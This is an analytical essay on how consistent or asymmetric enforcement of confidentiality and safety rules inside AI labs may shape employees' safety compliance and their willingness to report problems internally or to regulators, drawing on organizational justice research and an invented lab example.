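# Fair Enforcement and Safety Compliance Inside AI Labs

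## What fair enforcement means and which rules AI labs enforce

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like other employers, they enforce rules on secrecy, conduct and contracts against their staff. They also have rules that bind the company itself, which cover the tests a new model has to go through, the safeguards customers' access depends on, and who signs off. Whether an employee reports a colleague for skipping one of those tests may depend partly on how the company has treated people who broke other rules.

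Enforcement fairness is the extent to which employees believe that their employer applies its rules consistently, gets the facts right, gives reasons, and lets the accused respond. Asymmetric enforcement means applying a rule differently by rank, by viewpoint, or over time, or enforcing one kind of rule strictly and another loosely. No known study has measured whether AI lab staff who see asymmetric enforcement become less careful about safety or less willing to report problems. The evidence is indirect and consists of psychological theory, research in other industries, a few documented disputes at labs, and what people who work there have said.

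### How people judge fairness

Organizational justice is the study of how fair employees think their employer is and the effects of those perceptions. Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* traces the field's central ideas to three bodies of work. The oldest concerns distributive justice, the perceived fairness of an outcome. In 1965 J. Stacy Adams argued that people compare the ratio of what they get to what they put in with someone else's ratio. In discipline, the corresponding ratio is penalty to offence. An engineer fired over a leak will look at what happened to the last person who leaked, whom lawyers call a comparator.

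Procedural justice, the perceived fairness of the process behind an outcome, came out of research on courtrooms. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people in a legal dispute judge the procedure separately from the verdict, and think better of it when they had a chance to present their case. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag added interactional justice in 1986, after studying recruitment, because people also care whether the person delivering a decision treats them with respect and explains it honestly. A single dismissal can raise all of these concerns. The employee may think the penalty is too heavy for the offence, believe the investigators never heard her side, or suspect that her manager gave her a false reason.

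Colquitt reports that ratings of distributive and procedural justice typically correlate in the .50s, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so their effects are hard to separate in surveys. But the two seem to predict different things. When Robert Folger and Mary Konovsky surveyed workers at a manufacturing plant about their latest pay rise, the fairness of the procedure better predicted commitment to the company and trust in the supervisor, while the fairness of the amount better predicted satisfaction with pay. If lab staff react the same way, a lab would lose trust over a badly run investigation even if the penalty was right.

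What makes a procedure fair? The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria in 1980, and most later research has used some version of them. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, gives definitions that carry over easily to a workplace:

- *Consistency* is similar treatment across people and over time. Two engineers who each leave a laptop unlocked get the same warning.
- *Lack of bias* means keeping favouritism out of the decision, or, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) put it, deciding "without self-interest". A manager named in a complaint does not choose the investigator.
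- *Accuracy* is getting the decision right. Before accusing someone of copying a file, the security team checks the access log.
- *Correctability* is the chance to undo a mistake. A suspended employee can appeal to someone who had no part in the suspension.
- *Representation* gives those affected a part in the decision. The accused employee gives an account before the company settles on a penalty.
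- *Ethicality* is conformity with ordinary moral standards. Investigators do not trawl through an employee's medical messages for grounds to issue a warning.

Consistency matters most here, though the evidence is mixed on how much it matters to people when they judge fairness. Tyler cites four earlier studies in which the people affected by decisions treated it as the main criterion. One of them found that people relied more on consistency across people than on consistency over time. In 1984 telephone interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, Tyler found seven issues that contributed independently to their judgments. These included bias, the chance to be heard, the quality of decisions and the correction of errors, but not consistency. A likely reason is that a driver stopped by the police doesn't know how the officer treated the previous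 driver. Staff at a lab share offices and chat channels with the people whose cases they would compare, so consistency probably matters more to them than it did to the Chicago residents.

All of this concerns perceived fairness, which can differ from actual fairness. *How do we know when we are treated fairly?* distinguishes justice rules, which are the standards, from fairness judgments, which are the conclusions people reach by applying them. Those judgments also depend on the person making them. OSHwiki's *Organisational Justice*, an article in the European Union's workplace-safety encyclopedia, cites a meta-analysis of 190 studies in which better-paid employees saw their employers as fairer, while people prone to feeling distressed in any situation saw procedures and personal treatment as less fair. Lab staff tend to be very well paid, so a good score on a fairness survey might partly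 reflect their salaries.

Perceived fairness can differ from actual fairness in either direction. Employers usually keep disciplinary files private, so colleagues may think a justified dismissal was unfair because they can't see the access log behind it. A considerate manager with a plausible explanation can also make a biased decision look fair. Perception drives behaviour, but a lab needs the facts to know whether to change its enforcement or just explain it better. OSHwiki cautions that justice ratings predict employees' attitudes better than their behaviour, a limitation that applies to this whole subject.

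### Four kinds of rule

Confidentiality and access rules determine who may open a lab's code, unreleased test results and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and whom staff may tell about them. Security staff, lawyers and human resources enforce these rules against individual employees, and the penalty can be dismissal. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the researchers dispute this account.

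Employment and exit contracts extend some of the same duties beyond the last day of work. The legal department enforces these contracts against current and former staff by threatening to sue or withholding money. Some contain a nondisparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company. OpenAI's use of such terms in its exit contracts became a public controversy in 2024. A nondisparagement clause can keep people quiet even if the company never invokes it, because former employees don't know whether it will.

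Safety frameworks are rules that a lab writes for itself, stating which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab develops it further or releases it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The original version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic (2026) still describes the policy as a "voluntary framework", although legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Regulators therefore now have some part in enforcement,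 but the labs still do most of the day-to-day work.

In a launch review, a lab applies its framework to a particular model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in unusual detail. It covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before release, staff test the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, which either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The panel then recommends release, asks for more evidence,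 or recommends stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's advisory panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and appoints the panel's members and chair. Leadership can also decide without the panel's participation, and OpenAI states that the panel cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above both and oversees major model releases, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's AI summit in Paris. This design does badly on Leventhal's second criterion, because the executives with the most to gain from a launch choose the people who review it and may overrule them. There is still a reasonable case for the design, since someone has to be answerable for a release, and an advisory panel with a veto could stall one without being answerable for anything.

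Under the framework, employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and of the panel's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where it substantiates a report, a phrase that does not specify a penalty. In November 2026, OpenAI also started a pilot with outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who work on site, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

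Who is responsible for this inside the company is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An employee may find it harder to learn who would act on a breach of the framework than who would act on a leak.

### How enforcement becomes uneven

Tarn, an invented lab, has two rules: unreleased test results stay inside the company, and no model goes to customers until staff have finished the biosecurity tests and a review panel has read the results.

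The most familiar form of uneven enforcement is treating people differently by rank. A Tarn engineer forwards test results to a personal email account to work on them over the weekend, and Tarn fires him. A vice president does the same and gets a reminder. There may be an innocent explanation that colleagues who know only about the two emails will not see. For example, the vice president may have a formal permission that the engineer lacks, or Tarn may have penalized the vice president in private.

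Enforcement can also depend on viewpoint. Suppose two researchers each post a chart from the same unreleased test. Security takes no action against the one who praises the model but investigates the one who writes that Tarn rushed the testing. Tarn can truthfully say that the second researcher broke the confidentiality rule. But if the criticism prompted the investigation, the rule is a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. The researcher who praised the model is then the comparator, whose different treatment exposes the pretext.

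Enforcement can be asymmetric over time. Suppose that in March the panel holds back a release for two weeks because one biosecurity test is unfinished. In September the same test is unfinished, but a competitor is about to launch, and Tarn's chief executive grants a waiver, which lets a project depart from a rule that otherwise applies. If Tarn had concluded over the summer that the test was worthless and told staff so, the September decision would have followed a revised rule, and nobody could fairly have called it inconsistent. Real frameworks change so often that revisions and waivers are hard to tell apart. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between late April and early July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, after its Astra model came near a critical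 threshold for cyberattacks. A lab that rewrites a threshold just as a model approaches it may have learned something from the model or may simply want to release it, and staff who weren't involved in the decision will struggle to tell which.

The last form is asymmetry between kinds of rule. The fired engineer's case and the September release together show that Tarn is strict on secrecy and loose on safety. Some of this gap would exist even at a well-meaning company, because leaks are easier to prove. An access log records a name, a file and a time. OpenAI's safety standard, by comparison, is whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Many people share in that judgment, and a wrong answer may never come to light. But the same gap would also exist at a company that cared more about its secrets than about safety, and an engineer working there would have trouble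 telling which kind of company it was.

This form also fits the research least well. Leventhal's consistency criterion covers differences between people and over time, including differences by rank or viewpoint and the September waiver. It does not cover a company that applies each rule equally to everyone but takes one rule far more seriously than another. The closest criterion is lack of bias, in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's sense of deciding without self-interest, because the company has an interest in preventing leaks, which hurt it, and in avoiding launch delays, which cost it money. Findings about consistency therefore apply to this form only by analogy, even though it is the form that bears most directly on safety.

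### Even enforcement can still be harsh

Tarn could enforce its email rule consistently and very harshly by firing both the vice president and the engineer, or consistently and leniently by letting both off. If both were fired, the engineer could still object that losing a job is too severe a penalty for a weekend's convenience. That complaint concerns distributive justice, and comparing the engineer's treatment with the vice president's can't settle it. Even harsh enforcement can seem fair, though. MacCoun (2005), reviewing three decades of research on law and society, finds that people care deeply about how authorities reach decisions, even when the result goes against them.

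More consistency is not always better. Tyler gives the example of criminal sentencing, where judges can fit a sentence to the individual offender only if they are free to give different sentences for the same crime. Similarly, if one employee leaks a file out of carelessness and another sells the same file to a competitor, it would be plainly wrong for a lab to treat them identically. But people can also cite individual circumstances to excuse a favoured colleague, so a lab that allows for circumstances has to be able to explain why it treated two cases differently. If a lab has been punishing powerful people less than everyone else, it can remove the disparity by punishing the powerful more or everyone else less. There is no reason to assume that both changes would have the same effect on whether people report problems.

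### What staff might do differently

Unfair enforcement could change several kinds of behaviour, which do not all change together. Following safety rules means doing the work as the rules require, such as running the whole test and recording a bad result. Internal reporting means raising a concern with a manager, a committee, a hotline or the board. External disclosure means taking a concern to a regulator, a legislator, an outside researcher, a journalist or the public. Resignation may come with or without a public statement. Concealment includes both staying silent about a known safety problem and actively hiding it.

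A Tarn engineer might run every test exactly as written and never mention that the tests are too easy. Another might report internally, get no answer, and go to a regulator a month later. Fear of punishment would tend to reduce all reporting, whereas loss of trust in the company's own channels could reduce internal reports and lead more people to report outside the company. A study that counts only hotline calls would record a fall in both cases. It might record the same fall at a lab that had fixed its problems, because concealed problems, like fixed ones, produce few calls.

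Tarn's two rules can also make external disclosure an offence. An engineer who sends the unfinished biosecurity results to a regulator breaks the first rule to report a breach of the second. The people who decide whether to punish her for the leak may be the same people who approved the release.

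## Theories of why unfair enforcement changes reporting

Suppose Tarn fires the researcher who wrote that the company had rushed its testing. A month later, a vice president ships a model before staff have finished the biosecurity tests and is not punished. Everyone at the company hears about both cases. Then an engineer notices that a colleague has recorded a failed safety test as a pass. She can report it internally, take it to a regulator, or keep quiet. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have different theories of how the two earlier cases would affect her choice.

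### Deterrence

According to deterrence theory, someone tempted to break a rule compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If skipping a test saves an engineer a week he values at 50 points, and he counts dismissal as a loss of 300, he will skip the test whenever he thinks the chance of dismissal is below one in six. The company can deter him by making the penalty heavier or by catching more people.

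When people can also be punished for speaking up, the same calculation undermines safety. The researcher's dismissal makes the engineer expect a greater penalty for reporting, so she becomes less likely to do it. Whether he deserved to be fired matters here only as a guide to what Tarn punishes. She has new reason to fear the review panel if she believes Tarn fired him for criticizing the testing, but not if she believes it fired him for posting a chart in public.

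The vice president's case is harder to explain by deterrence. Strictly speaking, the engineer learns nothing from it about her own risks, because she isn't a vice president. An exemption weakens deterrence only among people who expect to share it, such as the team on the next project, who may now assume that they can skip the tests too. So on this theory, leniency towards senior people does little harm as long as everyone else still expects punishment.

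Heavier penalties may lower the chance of detection, a side effect that the simple theory leaves out. Labs often depend on colleagues to notice a falsified result, and it is harder to report a friend who will lose his job than one who will get a warning.

### Legitimacy and voluntary rule-following

Most people follow most rules even when nobody is watching, which deterrence explains poorly. Tyler argues that this is because they regard the authority behind the rules as legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience, largely because its procedures seem fair. He and Steven Blader later extended the idea to groups such as employers. According to *Justice, Fairness, and Employee Reactions* (Colquitt and Zipay, 2015), fair treatment shows an employee that the group values her, which gives her a sense of respect, and that the group does the right thing, which gives her pride in it. Both lead her to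 identify with the group and care about its success as her own. She then cooperates more, both in what the group requires and in what it leaves up to her.

Reporting is mostly a form of voluntary cooperation, even where a policy requires it, because nobody can prove that the engineer noticed the altered record. Tyler's account therefore predicts that unfair enforcement will reduce reporting before it reduces visible rule-following. Staff would keep running the tests but stop mentioning what is wrong with them. The vice president's exemption also matters a great deal on this account, because the engineer can lose her pride in Tarn over a case in which she had no stake. She may also stop believing that Tarn is entitled to her obedience to its rules, including the confidentiality rule, which would make it easier for her to call a regulator.

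Which group an engineer identifies with matters. Colquitt describes three studies in which fair treatment by a supervisor predicted employees' voluntary help to the organization better than fair treatment by the organization itself. She might keep bringing problems to a fair manager long after she has stopped trusting the executives. One objection to the last step in the chain is that people who identify strongly with a company may conceal a failed test to protect it from embarrassment.

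### Fairness as a shortcut under uncertainty

When the engineer reports a problem internally, she gives Tarn her evidence and her name, and Tarn could use either against her. The psychologist Allan Lind regards this as one case of a dilemma that employees face all the time. Cooperating with an authority can bring them more than they could get alone, but it exposes them to exploitation. According to fairness heuristic theory, which Lind developed with Kees van den Bos, the engineer can't directly observe whether Tarn's leaders are trustworthy, so she judges this by how fairly she sees them treat people. Colquitt and Zipay cite a 1998 experiment by van den Bos and colleagues in which fairness affected people's reactions more when they had no other information about whether the authority could be trusted.

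People judge an authority's fairness quickly and keep that judgment until something surprising or important makes them reconsider, so early experience counts for more than later experience. In an experiment reported in *Primacy Effects in Justice Judgments* (Lind, Kray and Thompson, 2001), a supervisor refused to hear participants' explanations on one of three work trials. An early refusal lowered participants' ratings of the supervisor's fairness and their acceptance of the supervisor's authority more than a late one did, but only among those whom the researchers had first led to identify with the work group. If this carries over to labs, the first disciplinary case that a committed new employee hears about will shape her expectations for a long time, and a quiet improvement to the procedure two years later may not change them.

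Lind and van den Bos then broadened the theory into uncertainty management theory, in which people rely on fairness to cope with any uncertainty, even uncertainty unrelated to the authority. Van den Bos asked some participants to write about how it feels to be uncertain, and he and a colleague asked others to write about their own deaths. Both groups then reacted more strongly to fair or unfair treatment. More recently, van den Bos has argued in *Trust in Social Institutions* that personal uncertainty makes people more distrustful of those with power over them, and that clear information about how an institution works can help. Lab staff often don't know how dangerous the next model will be or whether the safety framework will be the same in three months. On this theory, one unfair case would reduce trust more at a lab than at a more stable employer.

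In another of van den Bos's experiments, participants' moods influenced their judgments of fairness more when they did not know how someone else had fared. Staff at a company that keeps its disciplinary files closed are in roughly the same position.

The theory predicts that employees who judge their leaders unfair are more likely to withdraw than to protest. They stop thinking about what is good for the group and start looking after themselves, which for the engineer probably means staying silent or finding another job. Colquitt and Zipay mention a field study of an international transport company in which employees who saw senior managers as fair were less inclined to leave. But participants in these experiments had no safety problem to report, so the claim that lost trust reduces reporting is an inference.

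### Rules that nobody enforces

A rule can also fail even when everyone is treated the same. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied an American gypsum mine and factory in the late 1940s for *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*. *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* (Burawoy, 1982) recounts that people at the plant followed its no-smoking rule only when the safety inspector came round. Gouldner called this pattern mock bureaucracy. Such rules usually come from above or outside and mean nothing to either managers or workers, according to *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book.

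A lab might adopt a testing rule to satisfy a regulator or reassure the public. If managers don't believe in the test and staff find it tedious, people skip it openly, and new employees learn that the rule exists only to impress outsiders. By the time the engineer sees the altered record, it doesn't surprise her, and reporting it would only make her look naive. She keeps quiet without being afraid or aggrieved. She may even think Tarn is a fair employer because it lets everybody off, in which case a fairness survey would miss the problem. Mock rules also help a manager who wants to punish a critic, since everyone has broken them and the manager can choose whom to charge.

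Researchers have mostly applied the idea to coal mines. Hynes and Prasad (1997), in *Patterns of 'Mock Bureaucracy' in Mining Disasters*, used it to explain the Westray mine explosion in Canada and argued that many mining disasters follow a period of open safety violations. Reveley and Singleton (2018), in *Carbon copy*, found the same pattern in early twentieth-century British collieries and at New Zealand's Pike River mine, which exploded in 2010. They argue that a mine in financial trouble is especially prone to it under the Robens system, a British approach from the 1970s that leaves companies much of the responsibility for managing their own safety. AI safety frameworks resemble that system, and the labs are under heavy commercial pressure. But some of the people who have to follow these frameworks also helped write them and believe in them, which was not true of the no-smoking rule.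 Both mining studies start from explosions and work backwards, so they can't show how many mines had mock rules but never exploded.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied members of an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so more likely to speak up. Resigning from a lab is exit, and reporting a concern internally is voice. External disclosure is harder to classify, because the employee is using voice but appealing to someone with power over the company, and she may have to leave afterwards.

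Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned the argument into a game between leaders and members. The leaders choose a policy worth *x* to the members and 1 − *x* to themselves. If the members leave, they get *a* and the leaders get *b*, and because leaving is wasteful, *a* + *b* is less than 1. Members who have not organized get an offer of exactly *a*, just enough to keep them. Members who pay a cost *w* to organize can bargain for half of what everyone saves by avoiding a walkout, which raises their share to (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. They will therefore organize only if

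*w* < (1 − *a* − *b*)/2.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.15. Organizing raises the members' share from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain larger than *w*, so they organize. If outside job offers improve and *a* rises to 0.6, organizing would raise their share only to 0.7, a gain smaller than *w*, so they stay quiet. If their departure would also ruin the leaders, so that *b* is 0, organizing is worthwhile again. Well-known AI researchers have both excellent alternatives and employers who would be badly hurt by losing them, so the model gives no clear prediction about whether they will speak up.

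In this model, loyalty can make leaving more painful, which Gehlbach calls an exit tax. That lowers *a*, so members are more likely to speak up, but leaders can also offer them less. Loyalty can instead lower *w* by making members feel they owe it to the organization to speak up, in which case they may gain from their loyalty.

Gehlbach also finds that leaders always have a reason to make voice harder but don't always want to block exit. East Germany suppressed protest at home while pushing some of its loudest opponents to emigrate. A lab that makes life uncomfortable for critics and then lets them leave on good terms would be following the same logic, and would lose the employees most likely to report a problem. However, Gehlbach assumes that leaders and members want different things, and acknowledges that the model leaves out useful information that members could give leaders. A chief executive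 who doesn't want to release a dangerous AI model, for example, benefits from hearing about the altered test record.

### A worked example of the reporting decision

The members in Gehlbach's model act together, as staff do when they sign an open letter, but the engineer with the altered record chooses alone, so her decision needs a different model. Let *B* be the value she places on fixing the problem, *p* the chance that a report fixes it, *C* the harm punishment would do her and *q* the chance that she is punished for reporting. A report is worth *pB* − *qC* to her, and silence is worth 0. She picks the option that is worth more.

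The numbers here are invented. The engineer counts punishment as a loss of 300. At first, she thinks an internal report has a 0.4 chance of fixing the problem and a 0.05 chance of getting her punished. For external disclosure, she puts those chances at 0.5 and 0.2. Then she sees Tarn fire the critic and exempt the vice president. She now thinks an internal report has only a 0.15 chance of working and a 0.25 chance of getting her punished. Her estimates for external disclosure do not change.

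| Value of fixing the problem (*B*) | When | Internal report | External disclosure | Silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Before | 25 | −10 | 0 | Internal report |
| 100 | After | −60 | −10 | 0 | Silence |
| 150 | Before | 45 | 15 | 0 | Internal report |
| 150 | After | −52.5 | 15 | 0 | External disclosure |

The same two events lead one employee to keep quiet and the other to go to a regulator, and the two differ only in how much they care about the problem. Before the events, anyone who values a fix at between 37.5 and 450 reports internally. Afterwards nobody does. Those who value a fix at less than 120 keep quiet, and those who value it at more than that go to a regulator.

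Either change alone would do much of this damage. If only the risk of punishment rose, the result would be the same, with silence below a *B* of 120 and disclosure above it. If only the chance of success fell, the few people with a *B* between 100 and about 129 would still report internally. A lab that promised never to retaliate but ignored what it heard would therefore lose most of its internal reports.

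Tarn could also frighten people out of going to a regulator. If the engineer came to think that external disclosure carried a 0.3 chance of punishment, disclosure would be worth −15 to the employee with a *B* of 150, who would then keep quiet too. With no leak or complaint, the altered test record would remain in place.

The model leaves out a lot, including the options to resign or to try the internal channel first and go outside after a month without an answer. It also can't show whether a real lab would see more silence or more disclosure, because that depends on how many of its staff fall on each side of the line.

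### Silence or provocation

The model treats *C* as a cost that people try to avoid, and it leaves out anger. Hirschman came to doubt this kind of reasoning about voice. He had treated speaking up as a cost in time and effort, but later wrote that this was appropriate to "normalcy". The American protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes see speaking out differently. The model can account for this by adding a bonus for the satisfaction of speaking. After the two events at Tarn, external disclosure is worth −10 to the employee with a *B* of 100, so with any bonus above 10 she would call the regulator instead of staying silent.

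Some evidence suggests that such a bonus exists, even for people who only watched. Colquitt and Zipay cite experiments in which people high in moral identity, who see being moral as central to who they are, wanted to punish the mistreatment of another employee even though it had not affected them. Other research they review found that employees would give something up to see an offender punished, but only up to a limit.

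Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano's fairness theory suggests that this anger comes from blaming an authority. People do so when the authority could have acted differently, should have, and would have left someone better off if it had. The vice president's case clearly meets all three conditions. Tarn could have penalized him, its own rule required him to wait, and its customers would have been safer. The fired researcher's case is less clear because he did break the confidentiality rule. So the exemption may anger people most, even though it barely matters in deterrence theory.

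Trust probably affects how strongly employees react to unfair enforcement. In five studies, Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos found that employees who trusted management responded especially badly when a decision was both unfavourable and unfair. The studies measured attitudes and intentions, and an employee who feels betrayed could give up as easily as go to the press. Still, the results suggest that a lab should worry most about how the employees who trust it will react, because cynical employees already expect some unfairness.

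An independent count of the problems, perhaps from an audit, would help a researcher tell whether unfairness mainly silences people or mainly provokes them. Silencing would reduce both internal and external reports while the problems remained, whereas provocation would reduce internal reports but increase external disclosures. It would help even more to find staff who had heard about the exemption but not the firing. Fear of punishment alone would give them no reason to change their behaviour, so a drop in their internal reports would suggest lost legitimacy or a belief that reporting is useless, and a rise in their external disclosures would suggest anger.

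### Whether consistent severity would be enough

Some managers would respond by being strict with everyone. Deterrence theory implies that this should work, and the worked example partly supports it. Suppose Tarn doubles the penalty to 600 but never exempts a leader or punishes a critic, so the original odds still hold. Both employees go on reporting internally. Only people who value a fix at between 37.5 and 75 stop reporting, so Tarn would hear less about small problems. If Tarn instead doubles the penalty after the firing and the exemption, both employees stop reporting, and external disclosure is worthwhile only for someone who values a fix at more than 240. A severe company can therefore have very few leaks whether or not its internal channel works.

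On Tyler's account, a company that fired people even-handedly but without giving reasons or a hearing would still lose the voluntary cooperation of its remaining employees.

Gouldner's study of a gypsum plant gives both sides some support. A lenient manager known as Old Doug ran the plant until he died in 1948. His successor, Peel, brought in new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision. The miners underground defied the new rule against absenteeism and got away with it. Workers later held a wildcat strike, and Gouldner concluded that the loss of the old leniency had destroyed their motivation to obey. But Burawoy points out that the company was also installing $1.5 million of new machinery at a time of stiffer competition and higher unemployment. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change had threatened the lenient regime. Burawoy thinks the strictness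 might have come even if Old Doug had lived.

Workers at the same plant accepted its other safety rules, which they had agreed on with management, and sometimes pressed for rules that bound their supervisors. They seem to have objected more to rules that one side imposed on the other than to rules in general. Burawoy doubts that a company under market pressure can share much of its rule-making, and his doubt is hard to dismiss for a lab racing a competitor to a launch.

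A lab could compare two divisions to test whether consistent penalties are enough to get staff to report problems. Both divisions would have the same penalties and the same chance of getting caught, and would apply the rules equally to senior and junior staff. One would also give reasons for each decision, hear the accused and allow appeals. Consistent penalties would be enough if staff in both divisions reported the same share of the problems that auditors found, but not if staff in the division with hearings reported a larger share. The lab could also check logs that staff don't know it keeps, to see who skips a tedious test when they seem to have no chance of getting caught. Deterrence theory predicts that staff in both divisions would skip it equally often, whereas Tyler would expect fewer to skip it in the division with hearings.

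## Employee surveys and whistleblower cases from other industries

Few employers would let researchers assign different disciplinary procedures to two divisions and secretly audit both, so researchers usually ask employees how fair their employer is and how they themselves behave at work. Employees who rate their employer as less fair tend to report worse behavior, but it is much harder to show that the unfairness came first. The large reviews also cover fairness in general, with no separate results for rules that a company enforces against some people and not others.

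### Fairness and rule-breaking

*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) pooled 183 studies of workplace fairness from the previous 25 years. It had no category for following rules, and the closest was "negative reactions", such as stealing from the employer or retaliating against it. *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) pooled 493 samples and used a broader category, counterproductive work behaviour. Most of the questionnaires used to measure it asked about rule-breaking, misuse of resources, aggression, gossip, sabotage and theft.

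Both teams divided interactional justice into interpersonal justice (respectful treatment) and informational justice (honest and adequate explanation). The table gives the average correlations. A negative correlation means that employees who saw more fairness reported less misconduct.

| Kind of fairness | Negative reactions (2001) | Counterproductive behaviour (2013) | Voluntary help (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
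| Distributive | −0.26 | −0.22 | 0.17 |
| Procedural | −0.27 | −0.23 | 0.23 |
| Interpersonal | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Informational | −0.29 | −0.23 | 0.30 |

These are modest relationships. If employees are split into two halves by how fair they think procedures are, and scores follow a bell curve, the −0.23 correlation for procedural justice means that about 57% of the half with the lower opinion would report more misconduct than the typical employee, compared with 43% of the other half. The relationship also varies a lot. After correcting for measurement error, Colquitt and colleagues estimated in 2013 that most of the true correlations lie between −0.09 and −0.47, so fair procedures have almost nothing to do with misconduct in some workplaces but matter quite a bit in others. The researchers tested several explanations for this variation, and none accounted for much of it.

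The last column may be more relevant to reporting. Telling a manager about a falsified safety test is closer to volunteering help than to refraining from theft, and voluntary help correlated most strongly with respectful treatment and honest explanations. But the analogy is loose, because the questionnaires on voluntary help asked about things like altruism and courtesy, and many people would find it discourteous to report a colleague. The averages for respect and explanation also come from only 13 and 8 samples, compared with 71 for procedures.

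The 2013 analysis also examined why fairness is linked to behaviour. Trust, commitment and a sense of being supported accounted for much of the link between fairness and voluntary help, but for none of the link with misconduct. Emotions, especially negative ones, explained misconduct better. If that holds in AI labs, a single unfair dismissal could lead staff who lost trust to stop volunteering information, and make staff who got angry more inclined to break rules, perhaps including the confidentiality rule.

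Discipline can create a correlation between perceived unfairness and misconduct even at a perfectly fair company. Employees who break more rules get punished more, and they may well think the punishment unfair. A survey would then show more misconduct among those who see unfairness, although the misconduct came first. Many of the pooled studies also collected all their data from the same people at the same time, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated some of the correlations.

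The 2013 review also excluded studies of how fairly someone else was treated, which is an even larger gap for the present question. Its averages describe how employees react to their own treatment, whereas Tarn's staff watched a vice president get away with skipping a safety test. The experiments in the previous section suggest that witnesses do react, but the 2013 review, the biggest on workplace fairness, doesn't measure how strongly.

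These averages also don't compare fairness with the obvious alternative, fear of punishment. Tyler and Steven Blader made that comparison in two studies of employees, published in 2005. They tested a command-and-control approach, which relies on surveillance and other outside pressure, against a self-regulatory one, in which employees follow rules because they want to. Legitimacy is part of the self-regulatory approach. According to *Employee Rule Adherence*, the Institute for PR's summary of the paper, the two outcomes were rule-breaking and adherence to company policy. Self-regulation had the stronger influence in both studies.

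This supports Tyler's theory, but it doesn't show that a company could drop its penalties. Surveys can detect a factor's influence only if it varies between the people surveyed. Colleagues at one company often face much the same monitoring and penalties, so the threat of punishment would look unimportant in a survey even if it made everyone comply.

Borry (2018) concluded in *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* that people are more likely to follow rules that are formal and consistent. This is what one would expect if asymmetric enforcement weakens compliance, though a rule that is consistent on paper can still have exceptions for executives.

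### Safety compliance and comfort with reporting

Theft and gossip differ from skipping a safety test. Gyekye and Haybatollahi (2014), in *Relationship Between Organizational Justice and Organizational Safety Climate*, asked about safety directly. They surveyed 320 Ghanaian workers, 102 from underground mines and 218 from factories such as breweries, textile plants and sawmills. The workers answered during their lunch break, with an interpreter for those who struggled with written English. They rated their employer's fairness and how closely they themselves followed safety procedures, and reported how many accidents in the past year had kept them off work for at least three days.

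The half of the workers who saw their employer as fairer had about one such accident each, while the other half had more than three. Perceived fairness had a correlation of 0.94 with safety compliance.

That correlation is too high to accept as it stands. Random error in two scales normally limits how strongly they can correlate. The limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 would mean no random error. Gyekye and Haybatollahi report reliabilities of 0.97 for fairness and 0.80 for compliance, so the limit is √(0.97 × 0.80), or about 0.88. A correlation above that suggests that both sets of answers also reflect something else, such as a worker's general feeling about the company or a habit of ticking the same end of every scale. Nearly everything else in the questionnaire was correlated too. For example, fairness correlated at 0.91 with a single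 question about job satisfaction.

The researchers considered this problem but thought that people often exaggerate it. They also accepted that good safety could lead workers to see their employer as fair, rather than the reverse. This is plausible, since a miner who has had three serious accidents in a year has good reason to think badly of management, however it handles discipline. The study shows that these workers connected fairness with safety, but its numbers are a poor guide to how much a fairer employer would improve compliance.

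Chen (2013), in *Organizational Justice, Comfort with Safety Reporting, and Perceptions of Hospital Safety*, studied something much closer to internal reporting. The thesis uses answers from 652 employees of a regional children's hospital in Canada (a 76% response rate). They rated how comfortable they were with reporting unsafe practices, reporting their own mistakes and suggesting safety improvements. When Chen tested all four kinds of fairness together, only interpersonal justice predicted comfort with reporting. It accounted for about 22% of the differences in comfort between employees.

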